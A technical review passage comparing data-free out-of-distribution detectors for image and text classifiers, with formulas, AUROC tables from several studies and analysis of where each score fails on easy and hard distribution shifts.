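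This score needs no data beyond the inputs, but every batch in the test came entirely from one dataset. This makes a shift easier to detect, because averaging four unrelated normal pictures halves the random variation in a channel's mean but doesn't shrink a shift common to all four. An operator can rely on this only if she knows that certain inputs belong together, such as a burst of pictures from one camera.

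For single pictures, Dong and colleagues train a small classifier on the vector of differences, so that it can learn which channels matter. This version does need data, namely normal pictures plus either OOD examples or normal pictures with their pixels shuffled. It reached an AUROC of 95.4% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which is a hard shift. The first five layers were enough for the best result on SVHN, but the result on CIFAR-100 kept improving as they added deeper layers. Networks without batch normalisation have no stored means, so Dong and colleagues computed them by running the whole training set through the networks.

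A later result seems to contradict the idea that stored statistics are useful. In *DisCoPatch*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) used ImageNet to train a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from artificial ones, here made by a second network learning to imitate the real ones. The discriminator's AUROC was 38.4% on hard shifts and 34.5% on easy ones when it normalised its activations with the stored statistics. With the statistics of the current input instead, its AUROC rose to 64.9% and 70.9% for single pictures, and to 100.0% and 98.1% for batches of 256. Caetano and colleagues conclude that the statistics acquired during training are ineffective for telling ID from OOD inputs.

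That conclusion holds for their model, but it is weak evidence about DMS or NMD. Their experiment scored each picture by the discriminator's output, which estimates whether the picture is real. It used the stored statistics only to compute that output, not to measure how far a picture's activations departed from them. The discriminator had also normalised with the current batch throughout training, so switching to stored averages changed the computation it had learned. Those averages presumably mix real and artificial pictures, because both kinds passed through the same layers, whereas an ordinary classifier's averages come from normal data alone.

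The near-perfect results for large batches have the same limitation as the NMD result, because each batch contained only ID or only OOD pictures. Caetano and colleagues address this by cutting one picture into patches and treating the patches as the batch. Their detector works well but requires training on normal data.

### Reconstructing typical inputs

Stored means are averaged over all classes, which can hide a mismatch with the class the network predicts. Suppose a channel averages 8 for birds and 0 for each of nine other classes, all equally common. The stored mean is 0.8. If the network classifies an unfamiliar picture as a bird and the channel's value is 0.8, that value matches the stored mean but is far below the bird average of 8.

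Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, try to recover the missing averages for each class. Their method, C2IR, starts from random noise $\hat x$ and a chosen class $c$, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\hat x,c)+\sum_l\lVert\mu_l(\hat x)-\bar\mu_l\rVert_2+\sum_l\lVert\sigma_l^2(\hat x)-\bar\sigma_l^2\rVert_2.$$

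The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the network towards classifying the picture as $c$. The other terms pull the picture's mean and variance in every layer $l$ towards the stored values. For birds, this produces artificial pictures with some bird-like content.

To score a new input, C2IR takes the predicted class $c$ and compares the input with the artificial pictures of that class:

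$$\mathrm{C2IR}(x)=\sum_l\alpha_l^c\,\big|a_l^c(x)-\hat a_l^c\big|.$$

Here $a_l^c(x)$ is a weighted average of the channel activations in layer $l$, and $\hat a_l^c$ is its average over the artificial pictures. The channel weights depend on how strongly each channel affects the output for class $c$. The layer weights $\alpha_l^c$ depend on how sensitive that output was to each layer while the noise was turning into a picture. Dong and colleagues needed OOD examples to learn which channels matter, but C2IR uses these gradients instead.

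On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, C2IR had an average AUROC of 97.5% over seven OOD datasets, compared with 94.8% for energy and 93.7% for the maximum softmax probability. Its AUROC was 98.8% on SVHN and 91.1% on CIFAR-100, but its FPR95 on CIFAR-100 (the share of OOD images that pass unflagged) was 41%. The class averages also worked better than the stored batch-normalisation means used directly.

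These results are strong for a data-free method, but they come from one network and one training set. The artificial pictures also aren't a general substitute for the lost data. When Chen and colleagues gave them to three detectors designed for real training images, the detectors' average AUROCs across three OOD datasets were 46%, 65% and 87%, compared with 99% for C2IR.

The main computational work comes before deployment. Chen and colleagues made 2,500 pictures per class, or 25,000 for CIFAR-10, and each adjustment of a picture requires a forward and a backward pass. They give no running time and leave efficiency to future work. If each picture took 1,000 adjustments, an illustrative figure, CIFAR-10 would require 25 million forward passes and as many backward passes. At 2,500 pictures per class, a network with SpeciesNet's 2,498 categories would need more than six million pictures. Once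 the averages and weights exist, scoring an input takes one ordinary forward pass.

### Smoothness between layers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image networks, often use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance from the current input, so it stores no statistics from the training data. Jelenić and colleagues therefore examine how the network transforms an input from one layer to the next. Their score, BLOOD, is based on the hypothesis that training makes these transformations smooth for inputs that resemble the training data but not for others.

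Let $h_l$ be the vector of activations in layer $l$. The Jacobian $J_l$ is a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each number in layer $l+1$ changes when one number in $h_l$ changes slightly. BLOOD uses its squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries:

$$\phi_l(x)=\lVert J_l\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial h_{l+1,i}}{\partial h_{l,j}}\right)^2.$$

A large value means that small changes in one layer have large effects in the next, which counts as evidence that the input is OOD.

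Computing the whole matrix would be slow, so BLOOD estimates the norm with pairs of random vectors $v$ and $w$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathbb E\big[(w^{\top}J_l\,v)^2\big]=\lVert J_l\rVert_F^2.$$

This works because the cross terms in the expanded square average to zero, leaving only the squared entries. Take a Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), whose squared entries add up to 6. If the entries of $v$ and $w$ are +1 or −1 with equal probability, $(w^{\top}Jv)^2$ is 16 or 0 with probability 1/4 each and 4 with probability 1/2, so its average is 6.

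Jelenić and colleagues use 50 pairs of normally distributed vectors per layer. For such vectors, the standard error for one layer is between 20% and 40% of the true value, so two runs on the same text can give noticeably different scores. The method needs no backward pass, because software can compute $Jv$ during the forward pass.

One version of BLOOD averages $\phi_l$ over all the layers, and the other uses only the last step, which produces the logits. That last step has to include a non-linearity, because if it were only $z=Wu+b$, the Jacobian would be $W$ and the score would be the same for every input.

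The main experiment used two pre-trained language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each fine-tuned on eight text-classification datasets. The OOD inputs came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied collection of text. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five runs, and includes energy for comparison.

| Normal data | RoBERTa, last step | RoBERTa, all layers | RoBERTa, energy | ELECTRA, last step | ELECTRA, all layers | ELECTRA, energy |
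|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 72.8 | 50.6 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 72.0 |
| Subjectivity | 74.7 | 52.0 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| AG News | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 80.3 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| TREC (question types) | 95.3 | 69.6 | 96.3 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| BigPatent | 89.5 | 87.2 | 85.8 | 96.7 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Amazon Reviews | 93.2 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 84.6 | 90.6 |
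| Movie Genre | 85.2 | 88.2 | 86.5 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 80.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 72.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 | 82.5 | 77.6 | 80.8 |

Jelenić and colleagues conclude that BLOOD outperforms other methods with similar requirements. For ELECTRA this is convincing, since the last-step version beats energy on all eight datasets and averages 87.0% against 82.0%. For RoBERTa it beats energy on only three and averages 80.6% against 83.4%. Choosing the better version of BLOOD for each dataset would help, but an operator without data can't know which is better. The Mahalanobis detector, which does need training data, beat both versions in 15 of the 16 cases.

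BLOOD seems to need a complex classification task. When Jelenić and colleagues cut BigPatent down to two classes, its last-step AUROC for ELECTRA fell from 96.7% to 71.7%, while that of the maximum softmax probability rose from 78.6% to 93.2%. They suggest that learning a difficult task changes the network more, which can make its transformations of unfamiliar inputs less smooth, while a simple task leaves those transformations largely unchanged.

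Jelenić and colleagues also tested two harder shifts. For semantic shift, half of the 20 Newsgroups classes were normal and the other half were OOD. For background shift, a form of covariate shift, the normal data were SST-2 film reviews and the OOD data were Yelp reviews, both used for judging sentiment. They report that BLOOD is more effective on background shift, but in absolute terms it has no consistent advantage there. With RoBERTa, its AUROC was 62.7% on background shift and 61.6% on semantic shift, while with ELECTRA it was 59.4% and 62.5%.

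The claim makes more sense when compared with results for other scores. On background shift, the maximum softmax probability reached only 54.3% and 43.0%, probably because Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues, which makes the networks more confident. The networks also classified the Yelp reviews more accurately than the film reviews, so flagging them would do little to catch errors.

### Nudging the input

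A post on the online forum LessWrong, *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights*, proposes a cheaper test of sensitivity. It changes the input slightly and measures how much an internal representation $h$ turns:

$$\mathrm{TURN}(x)=\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big).$$

TURN is a label used only in this report. A cosine near 1 means the representation barely turned, which counts as evidence that the input is OOD. The post's author reasons that a network must discard information and gives more of its internal space to the kinds of input it saw in training. By this reasoning, it "pinches" other inputs together, so a nudge moves them less.

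A commenter objected that a network could reasonably be more sensitive in some parts of the normal distribution than in others, which would break the measure. The author replied by explaining the pinching idea, but this doesn't resolve the objection. Sensitivity could vary so much among normal inputs that they overlap with unfamiliar ones, and only measurements on many inputs could show whether it does.

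The evidence in the post is four images comparing photographs with scribbled-on photographs. The commenter found even the difference between the first two unimpressive. The author also mentions that another user replicated the result in language models, and maintains that the choice of layer doesn't matter, but gives no AUROC.

BLOOD treats high sensitivity as the warning sign, which is the opposite of TURN. The two can be compatible because BLOOD measures the absolute size of changes between neighbouring layers, while TURN measures an angle. For example, a sideways change of 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6°, but a vector of length 2 by about 27°. ODIN is based on the finding that small pixel changes affect the network's confidence more for normal pictures, which is closer to the LessWrong idea.

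### What each score requires

| Score | Network | Backward pass for each input | Reconstructed images | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaFR | Linear final layer | No | No | None |
| IN- versions of DMS and DSS | Any, with known input normalisation | No | No | None |
| DMS, DMS-AOS, DSS, DSS-EXT | Batch normalisation | No | No | None |
| NMD, simple average | Batch normalisation | No | No | Several inputs from one source, as tested |
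| NMD, trained classifier | Batch normalisation, or training data to compute the means | No | No | Normal data, plus real or pixel-shuffled OOD examples |
| C2IR | Batch normalisation | No, but many during preparation | Yes, 2,500 per class | None |
| BLOOD | Differentiable layers; tested on Transformers | No | No | 50 random vector pairs per layer |
| TURN | Any with accessible internal activations | No | No | A second forward pass and a choice of nudge |

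## Which data-free scores fail on easy shifts and which on hard ones

In 2021, Begon and Geurts compared 18 data-free scores on the same networks and images. They used three image networks (ResNet-50, WideResNet-40 and DenseNet-121) and three sets of normal images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each CIFAR dataset, they trained every network three times from different random starting weights. For ImageNet, they downloaded one trained network of each type, so those results don't show how much the scores' performance varies between training runs.

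The OOD images ranged from easy to hard:

- random noise, with pixel values centred on 0.5 on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright)
- SVHN house numbers
- MNIST handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, both small grey pictures
- Tiny ImageNet, or the two CIFAR datasets when ImageNet was the normal data
- LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches.

These are small, old benchmarks. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the network designs were four or five years old when the study came out. The results explain why particular scores fail, but they can't establish how well the scores would work on a modern network or a real camera feed.

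### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives AUROCs in per cent for ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaged over the three runs.

| Score | Noise | SVHN | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP (maximum probability) | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 90.1 |
| T1000 (temperature 1000) | 83.2 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| ODIN | 91.4 | 90.2 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 92.4 |
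| ANG (angle) | 91.8 | 93.4 | 94.2 | 94.8 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| ANG++ (angle, positive weights) | 99.9 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 86.1 | 88.4 |
| IN-DMS (input means) | 7.9 | 60.5 | 98.6 | 71.9 | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| DMS (stored means) | 100.0 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 69.4 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| DMS-AOS (means and spread) | 99.3 | 4.7 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| DSS (stored spread) | 99.9 | 96.5 | 70.3 | 62.2 | 55.0 | 47.4 |

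The scores from the network's output and last layer are at least 83% in every column. The scores that use input or stored statistics range from 5% to 100%, so an operator who picks one of them is relying on a guess about which kind of shift will occur.

IN-DMS measures how far a picture's average colour is from the training average. Handwritten digits are mostly black, so their averages are far below it and the score detects them. Noise pixels centre on a value close to the CIFAR-10 average, and averaging over 1,024 pixels leaves almost no difference between noise pictures. Real photographs include bright skies and dark forests, so their averages are usually further from the training average than those of noise. IN-DMS therefore ranks noise as more normal than the photographs, with an AUROC of 7.9%.

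DMS catches the noise because it also uses the inner layers, which compute each value from a patch of neighbouring pixels in all three colours. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar in a photograph but unrelated in noise, so photographs and noise produce very different activations even when their overall averages match.

DMS fails on photographs of new classes. A bedroom has edges, textures and shadows much like those in the training pictures, and the stored means pool all classes. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not 34.2% or 22.7%. The lower figures probably arise because normal pictures strongly activate the channels for their own class, while an unfamiliar picture that activates no channel strongly can stay closer to the mean. Begon and Geurts don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the AUROC of DMS-AOS on Tiny ImageNet fell from 34% to 23% as the network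 learned its classes.

On SVHN, DMS-AOS gets 4.7% and DSS gets 96.5%, although both use the same stored statistics. SVHN's house-number images tend to have low contrast, which probably lowers DMS-AOS but raises DSS.

T1000 does worse on noise than on any other OOD set in the table, including the hard ones. Training never penalises a network for being confident about noise. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) cites a known result that ReLU classifiers can be arbitrarily confident far from the training data. That result doesn't strictly cover the noise here, which has ordinary pixel values, but it does mean that the architecture doesn't in general prevent overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

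ANG++, which ignores evidence against the predicted class, reaches 99.9% on noise but has a somewhat lower AUROC than ANG on the two sets of natural photographs.

For each OOD set, Begon and Geurts also trained a simple linear classifier on all the scores, using half of the normal test images and half of the OOD images. No operator in the data-free setting could do this, but it gives a rough idea of how much information the scores contain in combination. The classifier reached at least 99.7% on the four easy sets, so the main difficulty with easy shifts is knowing which score to trust. On Tiny ImageNet it reached 90.8%, only two points above the best single score, which suggests that the scores lack the information needed, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use.

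### Scores that rank inputs the wrong way round

An AUROC far below 50% is dangerous for an operator who has no samples to check it with. An alarm set to go off at high DMS-AOS will tend to flag normal pictures and let house numbers through, whereas a score with an AUROC of 50% would do no better than chance.

Reversing the sign in advance doesn't work either, because the right direction depends on the shift. A reversed DMS-AOS would get 95.3% on SVHN but 0.7% on noise. The direction also depends on the network and its training data. On noise, DMS-AOS gets 99.3% with the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and 8.1% with the ImageNet ResNet-50, so a direction chosen on one network could perform very poorly on another.

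She could instead flag values that are unusual in either direction, but she would need to know what value is usual. For DMS-AOS, the usual value is in theory about 1, so measuring the distance from 1 might be worth trying. Begon and Geurts don't test this, and conclude that in their setting they must discard scores with an AUROC far below 50%.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

The output and last-layer scores are weaker on CIFAR-100, where the networks classify 74% to 78% of test pictures correctly, than on CIFAR-10, where they classify 94% correctly. T1000 gets 78% to 80% on Tiny ImageNet, 73% to 74% on LSUN, and only 68% to 79% on handwritten digits, which ought to be easy.

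Begon and Geurts attribute the gap to the CIFAR-100 networks' lower accuracy. To test this, they paused a CIFAR-10 network's training when it was about as accurate as the CIFAR-100 networks. On SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, its T1000 results were within about two points of those for the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50. On noise, the results were 49% for the CIFAR-10 network and 90% for the ResNet-50, so accuracy explains the results on photographs much better than those on noise.

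Some of the CIFAR-100 figures for stored statistics look wrong. The IN- scores don't depend on the network, yet the supplement gives IN-DMS on LSUN as 32.7% for two networks and 42.7% for the third. On noise, DSS gets 0% with ResNet-50, 100% with WideResNet and 2% with DenseNet. A real difference between networks could cause the DSS results, but so could a processing mistake. It seems unwise to base an argument on these numbers.

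On ImageNet, T1000 gets at least 98.8% on noise with all three networks. DMS again detects noise but fails on LSUN, where it gets 38% to 52%. It gets 79% to 87% on CIFAR-10, which is surprising because these images are also natural photographs. Enlarging them from 32 to 224 pixels makes them very blurry, and DMS is probably detecting the blur. Begon and Geurts warn that resizing artefacts may make OOD images easier to detect. ImageNet also has many classes of dogs and trucks, so a good part of the CIFAR-10 test is covariate shift rather than new classes.

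LSUN is the hardest set for the ImageNet networks. T1000 gets 77% to 80%, and even the classifier trained on labelled examples reaches only 85% to 88%. Some LSUN pictures may contain objects from ImageNet classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random pictures from Places, another collection of scenes used as OOD data for ImageNet. After excluding unclear pictures, it found that 59.5% contained an object from an ImageNet class. The paper didn't inspect LSUN, but LSUN includes churches, and ImageNet has a class for churches. The benchmark counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts such a picture as familiar.

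No single score is best across these settings. ANG++ has the best average rank of the 18 scores for the ImageNet WideResNet but one of the worst for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet.

### Variation between training runs

Some averages in the CIFAR-10 table combine very different results from networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. On noise, T1000 averages 83.2% with a spread of 9.0 points across the three runs. NORM, the length of the features, averages 54.0% with a spread of 33.0 points, which is what three runs at roughly 20%, 55% and 87% would give. ANG++ has a spread of only 0.1 points.

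AUROC on noise may vary so much because it depends on where a single cluster of features lands. Noise images have different pixels but nearly identical statistics, so the network probably maps them to nearly the same features. The features of a varied set of photographs are more spread out, and for T1000 the variation in AUROC on Tiny ImageNet is only 1.2 points.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, found similar instability within a single run. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked its AUROC for detecting LSUN images. Late in training, the AUROC swung sharply from one checkpoint to the next while test accuracy stayed steady. Small random changes to the final weights had a similar effect. Switching to ODIN or energy didn't remove the instability.

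An operator has one network, and she can't tell from its accuracy whether she got a lucky run. She can partly check how it handles noise without any data, by generating some noise, running it through the network and looking at the probabilities. If the network gives the noise a top probability of 99.9%, MP is unlikely to flag it. A lower top probability would be mildly reassuring, but only about that type of noise.

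### How well the network is trained

Begon and Geurts also computed scores other than the maximum probability when they paused the training of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | T1000, noise | NORM, noise | ANG, noise | DSS-EXT, noise | T1000, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.2% | 49.2 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 94.7 | 77.5 |
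| 85% | 85.0% | 89.7 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 96.6 | 83.3 |
| 95% | 92.4% | 97.0 | 96.6 | 95.9 | 98.6 | 89.6 |
| 97.5% | 93.5% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 90.2 |
| 99% | 93.6% | 95.4 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 98.2 | 89.5 |
| End of training | 94.1% | 83.2 | 54.0 | 91.8 | 98.2 | 88.7 |

At 75% training accuracy, T1000 detects noise no better than chance. Between 97.5% training accuracy and the end of training, the network gains 0.6 points of test accuracy, while T1000 loses 14 points on noise and NORM loses 43. Begon and Geurts suggest that the network's growing confidence pushes all inputs away from the boundaries between classes. NORM's larger drop suggests that noise images also come to have longer feature vectors. ANG ignores length and loses only four points. DSS-EXT, the share of channels with an extreme spread, hardly changes because it doesn't depend on confidence.

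The late fall is much smaller on Tiny ImageNet, at 1.5 points, so overtraining mainly harms the detection of noise in this experiment. Other studies find a decline on photographs and text too:

- Cheng and colleagues saw the AUROC on LSUN fall while the test error was still improving. When they made a WideResNet wider, its accuracy kept rising, but its AUROC rose and then fell.
- *Unleashing Mask* (2023) reports a middle stage of training at which detection is better than at the end. The same study notes that, between different networks, the better classifier still tends to be the better detector.
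- *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) found that longer fine-tuning hurt detection in text classifiers, with one exception among its combinations of detector and model. Its main detectors need training data.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compared finished networks instead of stages of training. It averaged the AUROC of 21 detectors, several of which need training data, on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network (correlation 0.38). Above that level there was almost no correlation (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks were adversarially trained, meaning trained on deliberately distorted pictures, so they aren't simply undertrained.

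An operator should therefore distrust output and last-layer scores from a poor classifier, but can't assume that scores from a state-of-the-art classifier are more reliable than those from an ordinary one. Using a checkpoint from earlier in training would sometimes help, but developers usually release only the final weights.

### New classes from the same collection

Tiny ImageNet and LSUN differ from CIFAR-10 in more than their classes, because different people collected and processed the pictures. Begon and Geurts removed most of these other differences by splitting CIFAR-10 itself. One half had airplanes, birds, cars, cats and deer, and the other had dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. (Their text lists monkeys instead of frogs, but CIFAR-10 has no monkeys.) They trained a ResNet-50 on each half and used the other half as OOD data. They call the OOD pictures semantic anomalies, meaning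 samples of an unknown class that otherwise closely resemble the normal data.

| Score | AUROC, trained on the airplane half | AUROC, trained on the dog half |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 77.9 | 87.8 |
| MP | 77.8 | 87.6 |
| T1000 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| ANG | 76.8 | 87.3 |
| ANG++ | 74.5 | 83.4 |
| DSS-EXT | 48.7 | 58.9 |
| DMS | 32.3 | 37.0 |

When only the classes change, entropy and MP, two of the oldest scores, do about as well as any other, and ANG++ loses the advantage it had on noise. The stored statistics are nearly useless or worse, which supports the view that they detect differences in how pictures look, since there are few such differences in this case.

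The ten-point gap between the columns is odd because both tests use the same ten classes. Begon and Geurts describe the two networks as roughly equally accurate, at 95.4% and 97.6%, but the network trained on the airplane half makes almost twice as many errors (4.6% against 2.4%). If it also has lower confidence on normal pictures, their scores will overlap more with those of unfamiliar pictures, which could explain some of the gap.

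Splitting one collection in this way may be the study's most relevant test for a wildlife camera, because a new species appears against the same background and through the same lens as the known ones.

### How much the scores overlap

An operator would need only one of the 18 scores if they all carried the same information. Begon and Geurts examined whether they do for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, using principal component analysis. This method replaces correlated measurements with uncorrelated weighted sums, called components, ordered by how much of the variation each captures. They left out ODIN and analysed normal images, MNIST, noise and Tiny ImageNet separately.

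The first component captured about half of the variance, and roughly half of the components together captured 95%. The scores formed three families: those based on the output and last layer, the input statistics, and the stored statistics of all the layers.

The figure of one half partly reflects the choice of scores. Ten of the 17 scores come from the output or last layer, and many of these are near copies. T1000 and ACT, which is the top logit without its constant, have AUROCs within 0.2 points of each other on all six OOD sets. If those ten scores were identical and unrelated to the rest, a single component would capture 10/17, or 59%, of the variance. Scores within a family also differ. MP, entropy, NORM and ANG++ each split mainly between two components, so they may add information that T1000 lacks.

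This analysis measures whether two scores rise and fall together among pictures of the same kind, not whether they miss different shifts. The AUROC table is better evidence for that. DMS gets 100% on noise and 34% on Tiny ImageNet, while T1000 gets 83% and 89%, so each is better at detecting a shift that the other detects less well.

Later studies also find more overlap between scores from the same source. *CORE* (2026) reports correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 between a confidence score and a score for how well the features fit the known classes. The correlation was 0.75 in an older detector that computes both of its scores from the full feature vector. *CORE* also describes a pair of scores with a correlation of −0.06, but one of them had an AUROC of 50%, so it added only noise. The older detector and this last pair both need normal data.

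The pattern of overlap may differ for another type of network. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) computed the correlations between scores on held-out ImageNet pictures and found that they differed between ResNets and vision transformers, so it chose a different set of scores for each. An operator without normal data can't repeat that check on her own network, so she has to judge from how the scores work which ones are likely to be redundant.

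## Whether the failures persist in newer detectors and networks

The networks in the 2021 study were all convolutional networks, which build features by passing small filters over the image. Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Researchers have also proposed dozens of new detectors. If the failures came from old designs, they should be less common with these newer networks and detectors.

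Most of the newer evidence uses OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Its ImageNet version takes 45,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures as normal inputs and has two groups of OOD pictures:

- The near (hard) sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one.
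- The far (easy) sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (general photographs).

Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods and found none that was best on every dataset.

### Eighteen detectors on three networks

Shin and Kim reported results for 18 detectors on a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, averaged over the near or far sets. The first six detectors need no training data if the operator borrows settings for GEN and ASH.

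| Detector | Data-free | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | Swin-T near | Swin-T far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP (maximum probability) | Yes | 73.5 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| ML (maximum logit) | Yes | 68.3 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 89.6 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| Energy | Yes | 62.4 | 79.0 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 73.2 | 81.3 |
| GEN | Yes | 76.3 | 91.4 | 76.9 | 89.8 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
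| ASH | Yes | 53.2 | 51.6 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 46.5 | 44.6 |
| GradNorm | Yes | 39.3 | 41.8 | 73.0 | 90.3 | 47.6 | 35.5 |
| KL-Matching | No | 74.4 | 87.7 | 76.6 | 87.6 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| ReAct | No | 69.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 93.7 | 75.6 | 88.2 |
| DICE | No | 65.4 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 91.0 | 48.5 | 60.7 |
| ViM | No | 77.0 | 92.9 | 72.0 | 92.6 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| KNN | No | 73.9 | 90.7 | 68.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 89.2 |
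| Mahalanobis (MDS) | No | 79.0 | 92.7 | 55.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 91.5 |
| RMDS | No | 80.0 | 92.6 | 76.7 | 86.2 | 78.2 | 92.3 |
| MDS++ | No | 79.9 | 93.3 | 74.7 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| RMDS++ | No | 80.1 | 92.6 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 79.7 | 92.4 |
| SHE | No | 76.0 | 92.4 | 73.7 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| NNGuide | No | 57.3 | 74.3 | 77.5 | 94.6 | 60.8 | 81.2 |
| fDBD | No | 73.3 | 89.4 | 76.6 | 92.8 | 73.0 | 89.6 |

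RMDS, MDS++ and RMDS++ are variants of the Mahalanobis detector. KL-Matching compares the network's output probabilities with typical ones for each class, and NNGuide uses stored features of normal pictures.

ASH is the best of all 18 detectors on ResNet-50, on both groups of test sets, but it is close to useless on the transformers. On easy shifts, GradNorm falls from 90.3% on ResNet-50 to 41.8% and 35.5% on the transformers, where it tends to rank unfamiliar pictures as more normal than familiar ones. An operator who chose either detector from published ResNet-50 results and applied it to a transformer would have no warning that it didn't work.

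ASH probably does poorly on transformers because their last-layer features can be negative, and two of its three versions adjust the surviving features using the sum of all the features. Features of 5, 1, −2 and −4 add up to zero even though the first is large, which makes the adjustment meaningless. GradNorm relies on normal pictures having larger features, but ViT-B/16 rescales its features just before the last layer, which probably removes much of that difference. Shin and Kim don't test either explanation.

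Newer data-free scores can also fail on convolutional networks. One of them, RankFeat, removes the strongest component of the features before scoring. Zhang and colleagues found that its AUROC on the far sets was 53.9% for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 38.2% for a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes.

GEN and MP perform consistently across the networks. GEN scores between 89.8% and 91.4% on easy shifts and between 76.3% and 79.0% on hard ones. On hard shifts, the best detector that uses training data beats GEN by 3.8 points on ViT-B/16 and by 0.7 on Swin-T, while on ResNet-50 the best detector overall is ASH, which needs no training data. So recovering the lost data would help only a little with hard shifts, at least with these detectors.

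The lowest FPR95 on the near sets is 63.3% across all detectors and all three networks. Shin and Kim worked from the OpenOOD code, so this presumably means that a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar pictures would also flag 63% of the normal ones.

### Why hard shifts look normal

Shin and Kim explain the gap by what a picture activates inside the network. Each class has characteristic directions in the feature space. An easy OOD picture mostly fails to activate those of the class the network predicts, and this shows up in global measures such as confidence or distance from the training features as a whole. A doughnut that the network calls a bagel activates the bagel directions much as a real bagel does. Any difference lies in the finer pattern within the class, which a global measure averages away. Their evidence is that adding a within-class score, which needs training data, improved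 all 18 detectors on the near sets.

Bitterwolf and colleagues had found mistakes of this kind in 2023. Their best detector was Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pictures, it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts. The seal pictures contained enough information to identify the animals, because a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K's 21,843 classes labelled 92% of them as fur seals. Training a network on sea lions but not fur seals does less to make it separate the two.

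Part of the apparent difficulty comes from the benchmark. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected SSB-hard in the same way as Places and found that 41.6% of the clear cases contained an object from an ImageNet class. If those pictures scored like normal ones, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 79% on that set, because it would rank 58.4% of the pictures perfectly and the rest at chance. The near-set averages above therefore probably understate the detectors' performance.

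But contamination can't account for all of the failures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) built a new test set from ImageNet's own validation images and ran 21 detectors on it. The lowest FPR95 for any pairing of network and detector was 64.4%. One large transformer, EVA02-L, averaged 21.2% on other OOD sets and 65.0% on this one. Methods that reshape activations or weights, such as ASH, did worst as a group.

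### Easy pictures that slip through

Bitterwolf and colleagues also wrote 17 "unit tests", each a set of simple synthetic images, such as all-black frames, that any reasonable detector should flag. They suggested counting a test as failed when the detector accepts more than 10% of its images as normal. Two of the strongest detectors on natural photographs, ViM and Mahalanobis, failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

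On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM and Mahalanobis both accepted every black, white and grey image. MP flagged all of these, but it accepted 60.5% of the horizontal-stripe images on the version of the network trained only on ImageNet. These failures matter in practice because a covered lens produces a black frame. They also repeat the 2021 finding that a score can do fairly well on photographs and still miss trivial inputs, although ViM and Mahalanobis both need training data.

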